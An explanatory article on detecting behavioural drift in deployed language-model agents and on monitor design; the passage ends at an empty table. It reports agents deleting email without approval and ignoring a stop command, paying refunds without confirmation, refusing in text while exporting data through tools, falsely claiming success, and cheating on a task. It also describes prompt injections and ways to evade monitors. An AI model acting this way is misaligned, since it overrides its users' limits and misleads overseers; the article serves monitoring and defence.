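# Drift detection for deployed language model agents, and whether it can guarantee recovery

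## What behavioural drift is and what a drift monitor does

A language model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so its output can trigger actions such as database queries, emails and payments. Behavioural drift is a lasting departure from the behaviour the agent's operator approved. Drift detection means comparing a deployed agent's behaviour with a record of the intended behaviour and raising an alarm when they differ. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, drew on three workshops and 87 papers and found that the methods and vocabulary for monitoring AI systems after release are still immature. It lists drift detection among the unsolved problems.

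A scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, memory, document retrieval, tool access and control code. At each step, the scaffold assembles a context, the text the model reads, which has a maximum length. The model relies only on this context and what training has fixed in its weights. A rule that drops out of the context therefore stops influencing the next action, unless the model also learned that rule in training.

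### A refund agent

Suppose a shop deploys an agent that answers customers, looks up orders and issues refunds. A rule requires it to state the amount and payment method and wait for the customer's explicit "yes" before any refund. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service work, has nearly the same rule. Its retail agent must list the details and get confirmation before it cancels, modifies, returns or exchanges anything. The successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), keeps this requirement.

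An agent can make a mistake without drifting. *LedgerAgent* (2026) reproduces a run in which a customer asks for the $989.70 refund on a returned tablet to go to a Mastercard. The customer had bought the tablet with a gift card, and the policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on file. The agent offered the Mastercard anyway, and the run still received full marks. It would be drift if the agent repeated this error with customer after customer. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) distinguishes variation between runs of an identical prompt from a progressive change in responses or strategies. Only the progressive change is behavioural drift in the sense that matters to an operator.

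Data drift is distinct from behavioural drift. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) uses "data drift" for a change in the inputs a system receives, and "concept drift" for a change in which output is right for a given input. *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026) writes concept drift as P_t(X, y) ≠ P_{t+1}(X, y), where X is the input, y the correct output and P_t their joint distribution at time t. This formula covers both kinds of drift, because the joint distribution can change through the inputs or through which outputs are correct for them. The wave of unwanted gifts that the shop receives in January is data drift, but the agent's behaviour has not drifted if it still asks for its "yes". If the shop then extends the confirmation rule to exchanges and nobody updates the prompt, the agent behaves as before, but the standard for correct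 behaviour has changed. An agent can also drift while its inputs stay the same, as some of the cases below show.

### What makes an agent drift

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) groups the causes of model drift into unannounced updates by the provider, shifts in the inputs, and context windows so full that output quality falls. Agents can also drift because a scaffold rewrites their context as they work and because they read text written by strangers.

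A changed input can do harm indirectly. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, tested an email agent on a small inbox for weeks before giving it her real one, where it deleted her mail without asking. Yue had told the agent to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. By her account, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which a scaffold replaces older context with a shorter summary to free space, and the instruction was lost in the process. Tests on the small inbox could not have revealed this because it never filled the context.

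Provider updates come from outside the organisation that runs the agent. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects what users see, without corresponding public disclosure. The change may be to the model's weights, to the system around them (prompts, safety filters, routing between models) or to the surface, as when a service switches models mid-session. A model's name can stay the same when the model changes. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through several versions of the model, and only two of the nine providers examined in the paper publish a central table showing which dated version each such name currently refers to.

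Requesting a dated model version gives only partial protection against drift. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, sent byte-identical prompts to the same dated OpenAI model in September 2025 and September 2026, asking it to decide on investments in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. The pattern of bias across nine comparisons had changed (p = 0.005). For instance, the advantage for French names fell from 0.30 standard deviations to zero. A repeat five weeks after the second round found no detectable change. No single comparison remained significant under Facchini's strictest correction, so the evidence for drift is the joint pattern, and it is impossible to tell from the outputs whether the provider changed how it serves the model or replaced the model itself. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, queried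 189 model endpoints hourly for over four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed one, though Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly. Of the 37, 34 concerned models with openly published weights, and none concerned the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

Long contexts degrade performance even when nothing disappears from them. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Laban and colleagues in which models did 39% worse on average, over six kinds of task, when the specification arrived in pieces over many turns. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) separated the effect of context length on rule violations from the effect of losing the rule. The model GLM-5.1 never violated a company policy that was visible in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens (word fragments). When the context was replaced by a summary that omitted the policy, the model violated it in 60% of runs,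 and restoring the policy to that same summary brought the rate back to zero. Because 5,900 tokens is short by current standards, the result does not rule out that longer contexts cause violations.

Compaction is the best-documented cause. Across seven models, Chen found no violations when the policy was in the full context, but a 30% violation rate after a single compaction, with the same models and requests. The rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for two other models. It was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when the summary dropped it. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation but by only 6 for general safety norms, because models decline many dangerous requests without being told to. The shop's confirmation rule is specific to one organisation, so it is among the more vulnerable rules.

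Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found the same loss in longer work. Their programming task came with three rules against cheating. On average, about one was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth, even though the summary prompt included an instruction to state constraints that should persist. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries omitted 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent does not necessarily break a rule that is missing from its summary. In the programming task, cheating began before the first compaction, so compaction cannot explain why it started.

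The effect of compaction on a rule also depends on where the scaffold keeps the rule. Chen delivered one policy through different channels and then compacted the context. Violations did not rise when the policy was in the system message, which the scaffold preserved, but they rose by 50 points when it was a user's standing instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, describe a less visible memory failure, in which information that should shape the next response is dropped or misrouted while every component reports success.

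Finally, someone may cause drift on purpose. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a webpage that directed Perplexity's Comet agent to a user's banking site to extract credentials, and a flaw through which an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out sensitive files. An attacker can also cause an agent to lose instructions it already has. Chen planted text that told the summariser to omit the policy, and GLM-5.1 then broke the policy in 22% of runs, although it had no violations after ordinary compaction.

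### A formal definition

El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, give drift an exact starting point. Let xᵢ be what the agent reads from and writes to the outside world at step i. Let G(T) be the set of all acceptable executions of the task T, and let gᵢ be step i of one of them. The sign ≡ means "equivalent in effect". Drift begins at step d if two conditions hold:

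- for some execution g in G(T), xᵢ ≡ gᵢ at every step i < d;
- for every execution g′ in G(T), xᵢ ≢ g′ᵢ at one or more steps i ≥ d.

In words, the run matches some acceptable execution up to d and can match none from d onward. The printed conditions also hold at every step before the true onset, so d must be the latest step that satisfies both.

A refund might have just two acceptable executions. In the first, the agent finds the customer (step 0), finds the order (step 1), reads the customer's "yes" (step 2) and pays (step 3). The second swaps steps 0 and 1. A run that finds the customer, finds the order and then pays immediately drifts at step 2, because in both acceptable executions the agent reads the "yes" at that step. The definition needs a set of acceptable executions because, if the first were the only standard, an agent that looked up the order first would count as drifting from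 step 0 even though that order of steps is acceptable. El Hamraoui and colleagues note that acceptable runs may also split a sub-goal into more or fewer tool calls, or reach the same final state through different calls.

The second condition requires only one mismatch, so a drifted agent may look normal for several steps and then go wrong again. This can happen when a legitimate lookup also serves an attacker's purpose. El Hamraoui and colleagues acknowledge such interleaving, but their recovery method assumes it does not happen. One unconfirmed refund followed by flawless work also satisfies the definition. An operator who wants to distinguish a single uncorrected error from a lasting departure has to add a requirement of persistence across steps or cases.

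Drift can also begin some time after its cause. If a summary drops the confirmation rule and the next twenty customers ask only about delivery dates, every step still matches an acceptable execution. By the definition, drift has not yet begun, so a monitor that checks only the agent's behaviour has nothing to detect.

### Putting numbers on a difference

Nobody can write out G(T) for a real shop, so monitors measure something simpler. Many start from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, with texts of similar meaning placed close together. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. "Do you confirm this refund?" is (3, 4), "Please confirm your refund" is (4, 3) and "Your parcel arrives on Tuesday" is (−4, 3). Cosine similarity multiplies two lists entry by entry, adds the products and divides the sum by the product of the lists' geometric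 lengths, which are all 5 here. The two refund messages score (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. The first message and the parcel message score (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0. A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and one minus the score serves as a distance.

A divergence compares two distributions instead of two texts. Suppose every refund in the baseline month followed a "yes", but only half did this month. The shares of refunds with and without a "yes" are then (1, 0) for the baseline and (0.5, 0.5) for this month. The Jensen–Shannon divergence first averages the two distributions, which gives (0.75, 0.25). It then measures how far each distribution is from that average by summing p × log₂(p/m), where p is a share in the distribution and m is the matching share in the average. The results are 0.415 and 0.208, and their mean, 0.31 bits, is the divergence. It ranges from 0 for identical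 distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

Totals can hide changes in individual cases. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simpler statistic for updates, the probability that two successive versions of a system choose different outcomes for the same request. Suppose the shop replays 1,000 stored requests on a new version, and 15 move from "ask" to "refund" while another 15 move the other way. The divergence is 0 because the overall mix of outcomes is unchanged, but the *RADE* statistic is 0.03. Somebody should read the 30 requests that changed, though a nonzero value isn't necessarily a failure, because an update may change outcomes for the better.

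### The monitoring loop

Srikumar and Nguyen describe the task as observing agents, detecting failures and intervening before things go wrong. A monitor needs a standard to compare the agents' behaviour with, and a test of whether the intervention worked.

| Part | What it is | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A record or specification of intended conduct | The written rule, plus conversations that staff approved before launch |
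| Signal | The quantity the monitor measures | Today's number of refunds without a prior "yes" |
| Trigger | The rule that turns a signal, or the passing of time, into an alarm or a corrective step | Raise an alarm at the third such refund |
| Intervention | The corrective step | Put the rule back into the context |
| Check | A test of whether conduct, and whatever the agent changed, are acceptable again | Test new refund requests and review every refund since the onset |

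Many products do only part of a drift monitor's job. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that production monitoring tools can detect drift in a model's output, but that detection alone does not govern anything.

### Alarm, correction and recovery

At step 400, a compaction drops the shop agent's confirmation rule. The agent spends the next twenty steps on delivery questions. At step 421 it pays a refund without asking the customer to confirm, which is the onset of drift, and it does so again at steps 430 and 440. The third payment triggers the alarm, after a detection delay of 19 steps. The scaffold restores the rule at step 441, and at step 450 the agent asks the next customer for a "yes" and waits. This one case suggests that the agent's behaviour is back to normal, but the shop's accounts still need correcting because three customers hold refunds they never confirmed, and one of them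 wanted an exchange. Recovery is complete only when staff have settled those three cases as well.

El Hamraoui and colleagues treat recovery as a separate condition, which requires the final execution, including any repairs, to be equivalent to some member of G(T). Whether recovery is possible depends on what the agent changed in the outside world in the meantime, because resetting its message history does not reverse actions such as payments.

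Each event can happen without the next. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone noticed, and detection could not undo the exposure. In Yue's case, Yue noticed the problem herself. According to Willison's weblog, she sent messages from 6:00 to 6:03 in the evening, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW" (OpenClaw is the agent's software), but the agent kept executing commands and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

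Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, ran an experiment based on her mishap. Their agent, built on the open model gpt-oss-120b, had to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval before deleting them. It deleted emails without approval in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of 100 afterwards. When the researchers restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number fell to 13. Those 13 failures occurred even though the reminder came with no detection delay, before the agent had deleted anything.

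## Embedding-distance triggers: how they work and how they fail

An embedding-distance trigger raises an alarm when the texts passing through an agent have moved too far from texts that its operator approved. It doesn't need access to the model's weights, so it suits operators who rent a model from a provider, and it adds little cost per message. Its weakness is that the distance between texts is only a proxy for a difference in behaviour.

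Embedding-distance triggers come from data drift monitoring. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) described a system that the monitoring company Fiddler had already run for 18 months to catch changes such as a new topic in customer chats or a wave of spam. The paper treated such a shift as an early hint that a model might perform worse, but the operator of an agent usually wants to know whether the agent still follows its rules.

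### From texts to an alarm

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Collect a baseline set of texts and a current set, for example the agent's last 200 messages.
2. Convert every text to an embedding with the same embedding model.
3. Summarise each set.
4. Compute the distance between the two summaries.
5. Raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

The simplest summary is the centroid, the average of all the embeddings in a set. Suppose the shop embeds the messages its refund agent sends. In the baseline month, a fifth of them ask a customer to confirm a refund and have the embedding (3, 4). The rest give delivery dates and have the embedding (−4, 3). The centroid is 0.2 × (3, 4) + 0.8 × (−4, 3) = (−2.6, 3.2). In January, customers return unwanted gifts and the two shares swap, which moves the centroid to (1.6, 3.8). The cosine similarity of the two centroids is 8/17, or 0.47, so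 the cosine distance is 0.53, and a trigger with a threshold of 0.1 fires.

The straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the same centroids is about 4.2. Evidently AI, which develops an open-source monitoring library, offers both measures. Cosine distance lies between 0 and 2, but Euclidean distance has no upper limit, so its threshold has to come from trial runs. For sets of fewer than about 1,000 texts, Evidently AI suggests measuring the distances between samples of the baseline and setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of those distances. About one check in twenty will then raise an alarm even if nothing has changed.

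Bruin (2025), in *Balancing Efficiency and Sensitivity in Embedding-Based Concept Drift Detection for Deep Learning*, found that measures based on the distance between average embeddings respond quickly to small shifts but soon saturate. They can therefore detect drift, but they are less good at showing how much it has worsened since.

### Measures that use more than the average

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the texts pair by pair. It uses a kernel k(x, y), a function that is near 1 when two embeddings are close and near 0 when they are far apart:

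MMD² = mean k within the baseline + mean k within the current set − 2 × mean k between the sets

If both sets come from the same distribution, a pair with one embedding from each set is, on average, as close as a pair from the same set, so the terms cancel. The usual kernel is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²). The bandwidth σ determines how near two embeddings must be to count as close, and a poor choice can make the test almost useless.

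Another approach is to train a classifier to tell baseline texts from current ones, then test it on texts it has not seen. Its score is the AUC, the chance that it rates a random current text above a random baseline text. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and means the classifier found no difference between the sets, while 1 means it separated them perfectly. AUC can also rate a drift detector, as the chance that it scores a random bad case above a random normal one. Evidently AI gives 0.55 as a possible alarm threshold for the classifier and recommends the method as a default. Evidently AI's comparison used three text collections and two embedding models, and simulated drift by adding texts of one class. The classifier gave consistent results in all the tests, while Euclidean distance and MMD were less sensitive when the added texts were lukewarm food reviews, which are hard to tell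 from favourable ones.

Gupta and colleagues divide the baseline embeddings into clusters and calculate the share of texts in each. They then assign the current texts to the same clusters and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of shares. More clusters make the measure more sensitive, but the gain levelled off between 6 and 10 clusters. The same change in the texts can also look large or negligible depending on the embedding model. Word2Vec, an older model, detected drift poorly on all three of their datasets.

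All of these methods need a batch of texts. To judge each text as it arrives, an operator can instead measure its similarity to example sentences. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) proposes using a single example, a reply sampled at launch that fits the chatbot's intended persona. The design sends live replies that are too far from this example to review rather than blocking them, because legitimate replies also vary. *HoloAegis* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses two banks of examples, up to 300 averaged safe texts and 300 averaged unsafe ones. It scores a new text by whether its ten nearest neighbours in the safe bank are closer than its ten nearest in the unsafe bank.

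### Nautilus Compass

Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, applies example sentences to coding agents such as Claude Code. Compass is an open-source plugin, released in May 2026, for users whose agents forget constraints, repeat mistakes that the user has already flagged or invent past agreements. It has 25 positive examples, which describe good practice, and 35 negative ones, which describe known mistakes. When the user submits a prompt q, Compass embeds it and computes:

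score⁺(q) = Σ wₐ · cos(e(q), e(a)) / Σ wₐ, over the three best-matching positive examples a

score⁻(q) = the same expression over the three best-matching negative examples

drift(q) = score⁺(q) − score⁻(q)

Here e(q) and e(a) are the embeddings of the prompt and the example, and wₐ is the example's weight, which starts at 1. When users label an alert, Compass adjusts the weight of any negative example that fired, multiplying it by 0.7 if the alert was a false alarm and by 1.1 if it was correct. A high drift score is desirable, despite the name, because it means that the prompt resembles good practice.

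| Band | Rule |
|---|---|
| Aligned | drift above 0.05 |
| Deviation | drift below −0.032, or any single negative example with a similarity of 0.538 or more |
| Neutral | everything else |

In the deviation band, Compass adds an alert to the agent's context together with the examples that matched.

Wang considered using only the single best match but rejected it as too noisy, since one example could then raise an alarm on its own. The deviation rule still allows this. Suppose a prompt's three best positive similarities are 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48, its three best negative ones are 0.56, 0.52 and 0.51, and all weights are 1. The means are 0.50 and 0.53, so drift is −0.03, just inside the neutral band, but the alert fires because the best negative match, 0.56, is above the 0.538 threshold. The rule as printed can also place a prompt in two bands. If the positive mean were 0.65, drift would be +0.12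 and the prompt would count as both aligned and deviating.

Wang tested Compass on 100 hand-written prompts, half of them aligned with good practice and half deviating from it, and reported the AUC after each change to the design:

| Design | AUC |
|---|---|
| Abstract maxims as examples, compared through their centroid | 0.51 |
| Examples reworded as concrete first-person task descriptions | 0.79 |
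| Top three matches in place of the centroid | 0.79 |
| A multilingual embedding model in place of a Chinese-focused one | 0.84 |
| Ten negative examples derived from the test's own errors | 0.92 |

Rewording the examples had the largest effect, a gain of 0.29. A maxim such as "simplicity over cleverness" doesn't resemble anything a user would type, so its similarity to both good and bad prompts was low. Wang attributes a gain of 0.42 to this step, but that is the entire increase from 0.51 to 0.92. The result is useful to anyone who writes such examples, but a little worrying because it means the similarity scores depend heavily on grammar.

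The AUC of 0.92 does not estimate how Compass would do on new prompts, because Wang used the test prompts to improve it. In an earlier run, Compass classed 23 of the 50 deviating prompts as aligned. Wang rewrote ten of these errors as general negative examples, added them to Compass, and ran the test again on the same 100 prompts. Wang acknowledges this contamination. The band thresholds also come from those prompts. A simpler detector, which used the same embedding model with a generic list of bad-behaviour keywords, reached 0.75. Wang attributes the difference between the two scores to the curated examples, but the difference was only 0.09 before Wang added the rewritten errors. A scorer that assigned random numbers got 0.44 on this test rather than 0.5, which gives some idea of how far chance can move an AUC with only 100 prompts.

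The abstract reports a better kind of evidence, an AUC of 0.83 on held-out prompts from real Claude Code sessions, labelled by another language model. Section 4.7 explains how Wang built that set but gives no result, and states that the held-out numbers are still to follow. The only similar figure with a documented test is 0.8352, Compass's score on the hand-written prompts before the error feedback. The project's package page, Nautilus Platform's *nautilus-compass*, repeats "0.83 held-out" without giving the size of the test set or any breakdown. The number may be genuine, but readers cannot check it from either document, so it should not count as evidence of performance in real use.

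A more basic limitation is that Compass scores the user's prompts, not the agent's actions. The package page gives the example of a user who tells Claude never to claim a successful deployment without verifying it. Fifty prompts later, Claude claims success without checking. Compass would have scored the fiftieth prompt before Claude acted on it, so the score could not reflect the false claim. In the shop, "I'd like my money back for the kettle" gets the same score whether the agent then waits for a "yes" or pays immediately. In effect, Compass detects requests that tend to lead to known mistakes. That can be useful, although Wang found no significant overall change in models' behaviour when they received its alerts.

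### Texts that change while behaviour does not, and the reverse

The shop's January alarm was false, since the agent still asked for confirmation before every refund. Suppose that in another month the topics match the baseline, but the agent stops asking and writes "I have paid your refund", with the embedding (1.4, 4.8). The centroid moves from (−2.6, 3.2) to (−2.92, 3.36), a cosine distance of 0.0005. The harmless change in January produced a distance about a thousand times larger, so any threshold low enough to catch the harmful change would also have raised the false alarm in January. Evidently AI warns in general terms that no measure of change in the data strictly tracks the quality of a model's work.

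The shop can reduce the problem by comparing refund messages only with earlier refund messages. The January distance then falls to 0, and the distance for the missing confirmations rises to 0.064. But somebody has to know in advance which topics matter, and each comparison uses fewer texts.

Changing one word can reverse what a message reports, as when "I have now issued your refund" becomes "I have not issued your refund." *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports cosine similarities for edits to a long sentence about grants for former Fulbright scholars. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original. Negating the sentence gave 0.98, so the reversal changed the embedding less than the added emphasis did. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that short pairs such as "I go to school" and "I do not go to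 school" also have high similarity in standard embedding models.

An agent can also refuse a request in writing while carrying it out through tool calls. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes a leading model that answered a manipulative request for pharmaceutical data by saying it had to follow data protection protocols. In the same turn, it called tools that queried the clinical data and exported a document. A monitor that embedded only the reply would have detected only a polite refusal. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reproduced this split between refusals and tool calls in open models, using plain harmful requests instead of manipulative ones. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that a model's rate of written refusals is a poor guide to how safely it acts. When the prompt stressed safety, the paper's measure of the divergence between the two fell from 0.37 to 0.11 for a Llama model but was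 still 0.39 for a Qwen model.

Embedding the tool calls as well does not always help. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) describes a retail agent that called the exchange tool with a made-up order number, item numbers and gift card. The text of the call reads like an ordinary exchange request, so the embedding of the run stayed close to the average of successful runs. The call was wrong because no such order existed, and that information was in the shop's database.

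Naagarajan and Streif ran the most direct test of centroid distance on customer-service agents, using τ-bench and an agent built on the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the embeddings of successful runs and scored each other run by its cosine distance from that average. Over 660 runs, 64 of them successful, this distance separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUC of only 0.551. Two measures that ignore the meaning of the text did better, with 0.716 for the number of steps and 0.640 for transcript length. A distance computed from the model's internal states reached 0.787. Topic may explain part of the weak result, because the text distance scored 0.694 on airline runs alone and 0.612 on retail runs alone, both higher than on the two combined. The test concerns single failed runs rather than lasting drift, and in most of the failures the agent gave up, so the results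 may not apply to an agent that forgets a rule.

Changing the model that played the customer mattered even more. The text distance had an AUC of 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer, but only 0.547 when an open model did, with the agent's settings unchanged. The samples were small (21 and 13 successful runs), but the drop is large, and it occurred even though the reference average came from runs with the new customers. A trigger that does well in tests with simulated customers may therefore do much worse with real ones.

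### Baselines, embedding models and stray messages

Some failures come from the operator's choice of baseline. Operators often use a rolling baseline, such as last week's texts, so that harmless changes don't keep raising alarms, but slow drift can then go unnoticed indefinitely. Suppose the centroid of the shop agent's messages turns 5 degrees further from its original direction every week. The cosine distance from the week before is always 1 − cos 5°, or about 0.004, far below the threshold of 0.1. After 18 weeks the centroid has turned 90 degrees and its similarity to the original is zero, but the trigger hasn't fired. With a fixed baseline, it would have fired in week 6, when the distance reached 0.13.

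Li and colleagues use a variant with two running averages of a conversation's embeddings, one that adapts fast and one that adapts slowly, and raise an alarm when the two separate. The gap between the averages depends more on how fast the conversation is moving than on how far it has moved. An average that keeps a fraction α of its old value at every turn trails a steadily moving signal by α/(1 − α) turns. With α at 0.5 and 0.9, the averages trail by 1 and 9 turns, so if the conversation shifts by 1 degree per turn, they settle about 8 degrees apart, a cosine distance of 0.01, however far the conversation has moved. On 496 conversations, some containing attacks spread over several turns, the method scored an AUC of 0.73, against 0.68 for a single running average. The confidence intervals overlap widely, and Li and colleagues call the result promising rather than decisive.

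Human feedback can also move a baseline. When a user marks a Compass alert as a false alarm, the retraining command adds the prompt that triggered it to the positive examples. This corrects the detector if the user was right, but if the warning was real, the detector will treat similar prompts as closer to good practice from then on. Compass accepts a retrained set only if its AUC on the test improves by more than 0.005, which protects against a general loss of accuracy but not necessarily against a single mislabeled example.

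Replacing the embedding model invalidates stored embeddings even if the new model is better. A new model could preserve every similarity between texts but rotate the whole space by 90 degrees. "Do you confirm this refund?" would then move from (3, 4) to (−4, 3), its similarity to its own stored embedding would be zero, and the monitor would report enormous drift in an unchanged sentence. Wang's switch from a model with 512 numbers per text to one with 1,024 was safer, because a program can't compute the cosine of two lists of different lengths and would stop with an error. After any replacement, the operator has to embed the whole baseline again and reset the thresholds, because a cut-off such as 0.538 depends on how high similarities typically run in a given model. This is easy to overlook, as Compass's automated test shows. To save time, the test runs the older embedding model, and it passes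 any version with an AUC of at least 0.65, so its results are weak evidence about the detector that users run. An operator who rents an embedding model also risks the provider updating it without notice, as happens with language models.

Finally, a monitor may score text that the operator didn't intend it to score. Coding agents receive notices from their scaffold, such as a report that a tool has finished, through the same channel as the user's prompts. Compass scored these notices as if a person had written them, and technical words such as "timeout" matched negative examples about unrelated mistakes. Wang estimates that filtering out the notices removed 80% of false alerts in the project's own sessions. The filter skips the drift score when it finds a marker that usually accompanies such notices. It will miss a notice in an unfamiliar format, and it will skip a user's prompt that happens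 to contain a marker.

### Drift that leaves the centroid in place

Averages can also hide a change completely. Take a baseline in which half the values are −1 and half are 1, and a current set in which half are −3 and half are 3. Every value has moved, but both means are 0, so the centroid distance is 0. In an agent, something like this could happen if cautious replies became more cautious and bold ones bolder. Other measures give different answers about the same two sets:

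| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Centroid distance | 0 |
| Variance | rises from 1 to 9 |
| MMD² with bandwidth 1 | 0.93 |
| MMD² with bandwidth 10 | 0.004 |
| Classifier with a single cut-off | AUC 0.5 |
| Classifier that uses distance from zero | AUC 1 |
| Distance at which the two groups join | rises from 2 to 6 |

With a bandwidth of 10, the kernel treats all four values as close together, so MMD detects little beyond a difference in means. A monitor that tracked variance as well as the centroid would catch this case.

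The last row of the table comes from persistent homology, a method that describes the shape of a cloud of points. It links all points closer than some distance, gradually increases that distance, and records the distances at which clusters merge and loops form and fill in. Yang (2026), in *Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams*, tested whether these records reveal drift that simpler statistics miss. The study compared 8 topological measures with 6 conventional ones on two datasets, using two embedding models and five random seeds. When the arrangement of the embeddings changed but their centroid stayed exactly the same, the best topological measure had an AUC of 0.858, against 0.782 for MMD, the best conventional method (p < 0.001). The topological measure compares the distances at which clusters merge in the baseline with those in the current set.

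The advantage did not extend to other kinds of drift. Conventional methods did better when the mix of subtopics changed but the centroid stayed roughly in place, and every method had only moderate success in detecting a change of style. A topological measure took 37 to 45 milliseconds per batch of texts, which is fast enough for most agents. Yang constructed the drift in streams of text embeddings, so an AUC of 0.858 measures how well a method detects data drift and doesn't show that it would catch an agent that breaks rules.

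A later study, Kaleche's *How fine a change can moments see?* (2026), altered batches of 200 embeddings without changing their mean or covariance (the spread in every direction). With the usual bandwidth, the median distance between points, MMD barely detected the change, with an AUC of 0.60. At a quarter of that bandwidth or less, its AUC was 1.00. A better bandwidth might have narrowed the gap Yang found, although the two studies used different data and alterations, so their figures are not directly comparable.

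Kaleche found topological measures slow for how well they detect changes. Kurtosis, a fourth-power statistic that reflects how much points vary in their distance from their centre, caught every altered batch at a false-alarm rate of 1% and took 0.04 milliseconds. Persistent homology took 116 times as long, and its success depended on how Kaleche condensed its output into one number. One summary caught 75% of the altered batches and another caught none. When an optimiser shaped the changes to evade the mean, covariance, neighbour distances and kurtosis, the AUC fell to 0.61 for kurtosis and 0.60 for the topological measure. MMD with a suitable bandwidth stayed at 1.00, even after Kaleche let the optimiser target MMD as well. This test used one optimiser with one budget, so a stronger attacker might succeed.

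Kaleche also proves a limit on statistics made from averages of powers of the coordinates, such as the mean (first powers), covariance (second) and kurtosis (fourth). If the embeddings are scaled to a radius of 1 and a change of size ε affects a fraction f of the texts, such a statistic must use powers of at least ln(1/f) / (2ε) to be sure of detecting the change. For a change of size 0.1 in 5% of the texts, that is ln(20) / 0.2, or about 15. Rare and narrow changes, such as a new phrase in one type of refund message, can therefore go undetected by the mean, covariance and kurtosis together.

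MMD is outside this family and the limit does not apply to it, but its bandwidth should roughly match the size of the change. Over 26 measurements, the best bandwidth was typically 1.12 times that size. Operators rarely know in advance how large the drift will be, so they commonly run MMD at several bandwidths, which takes little compute.

### What a better distance can repair

Of the failures of embedding-distance triggers, a better distance measure best fixes missed changes in the shape of the embedding distribution. A monitor that adds a measure of spread, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) at several bandwidths, or a flexible classifier will catch many changes that don't move the centroid.

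The problem of missed negation can be only partly repaired. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* retrained an embedding model on groups of sentences that a language model had written to differ in negation and hedging, to make it more sensitive to both. Ordinary embeddings may already contain some of the missing information. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studied models that embed images and captions in one space. Adding "not" to a caption shifted its embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction, but similarity scores did not use that shift. If the same holds for agent messages, which these studies have not shown, a trained classifier could detect a negation that cosine distance misses.

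More computation doesn't necessarily help. Wang replaced cosine similarity in Compass with a model that reads the prompt and the example together, which in principle lets it weigh individual words. The AUC rose only from 0.9232 to 0.9240, and each score took 36 times as long to compute. This result is weak evidence about harder cases because Wang ran the comparison on the contaminated test, where the AUC was already high.

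Li and colleagues' results suggest that embedding distance is a poor signal when a request's safety depends on context. Their distance-based detector had an AUC of 0.99 on harmful requests that cluster tightly in embedding space, compared with 0.79 for WildGuard, a language model trained to judge safety. On XSTest, a set of prompts where context decides whether a request is safe, the detector scored 0.62 and WildGuard 0.98. A different embedding model seems unlikely to close that gap, since the detector's AUC stayed between 0.957 and 0.961 when Li and colleagues tried four embedding models on a test of toxic prompts.

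An embedding distance cannot detect a difference that is missing from the texts it compares. Suppose the agent writes "I'll wait for your confirmation" in two conversations with identical messages, but secretly makes the payment in one of them. A monitor that receives only the messages must give both conversations the same score, so no embedding model or distance formula can raise the AUC on such cases above 0.5. Including the tool calls would make the payment visible to the monitor, but detecting a valid-looking order number that does not exist would still require a database lookup.

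Embedding distance also doesn't distinguish acceptable changes from unacceptable ones. Even a perfect measure of change would flag the January returns, because the texts did change. To suppress that alarm, the shop has to specify that any number of refund requests is acceptable, but refunds without a "yes" are not. It can then check the second rule directly against the payment log, without embeddings.

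## Elapsed-time triggers: how often to check or refresh an agent

An elapsed-time trigger acts after a set interval, whatever the agent has been doing. It needs no drift signal, so a misleading signal cannot delay it. A weekly test would have run on schedule throughout the slow drift that a rolling baseline missed for 18 weeks. But the operator has to choose the interval, and the right choice depends on how fast agents drift. Measured speeds vary enormously.

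### What the timer counts and what it starts

A timer can count minutes, turns, tokens or sessions. A turn is one message to the agent and the agent's response, which may include several tool calls.

| Unit | Suits | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
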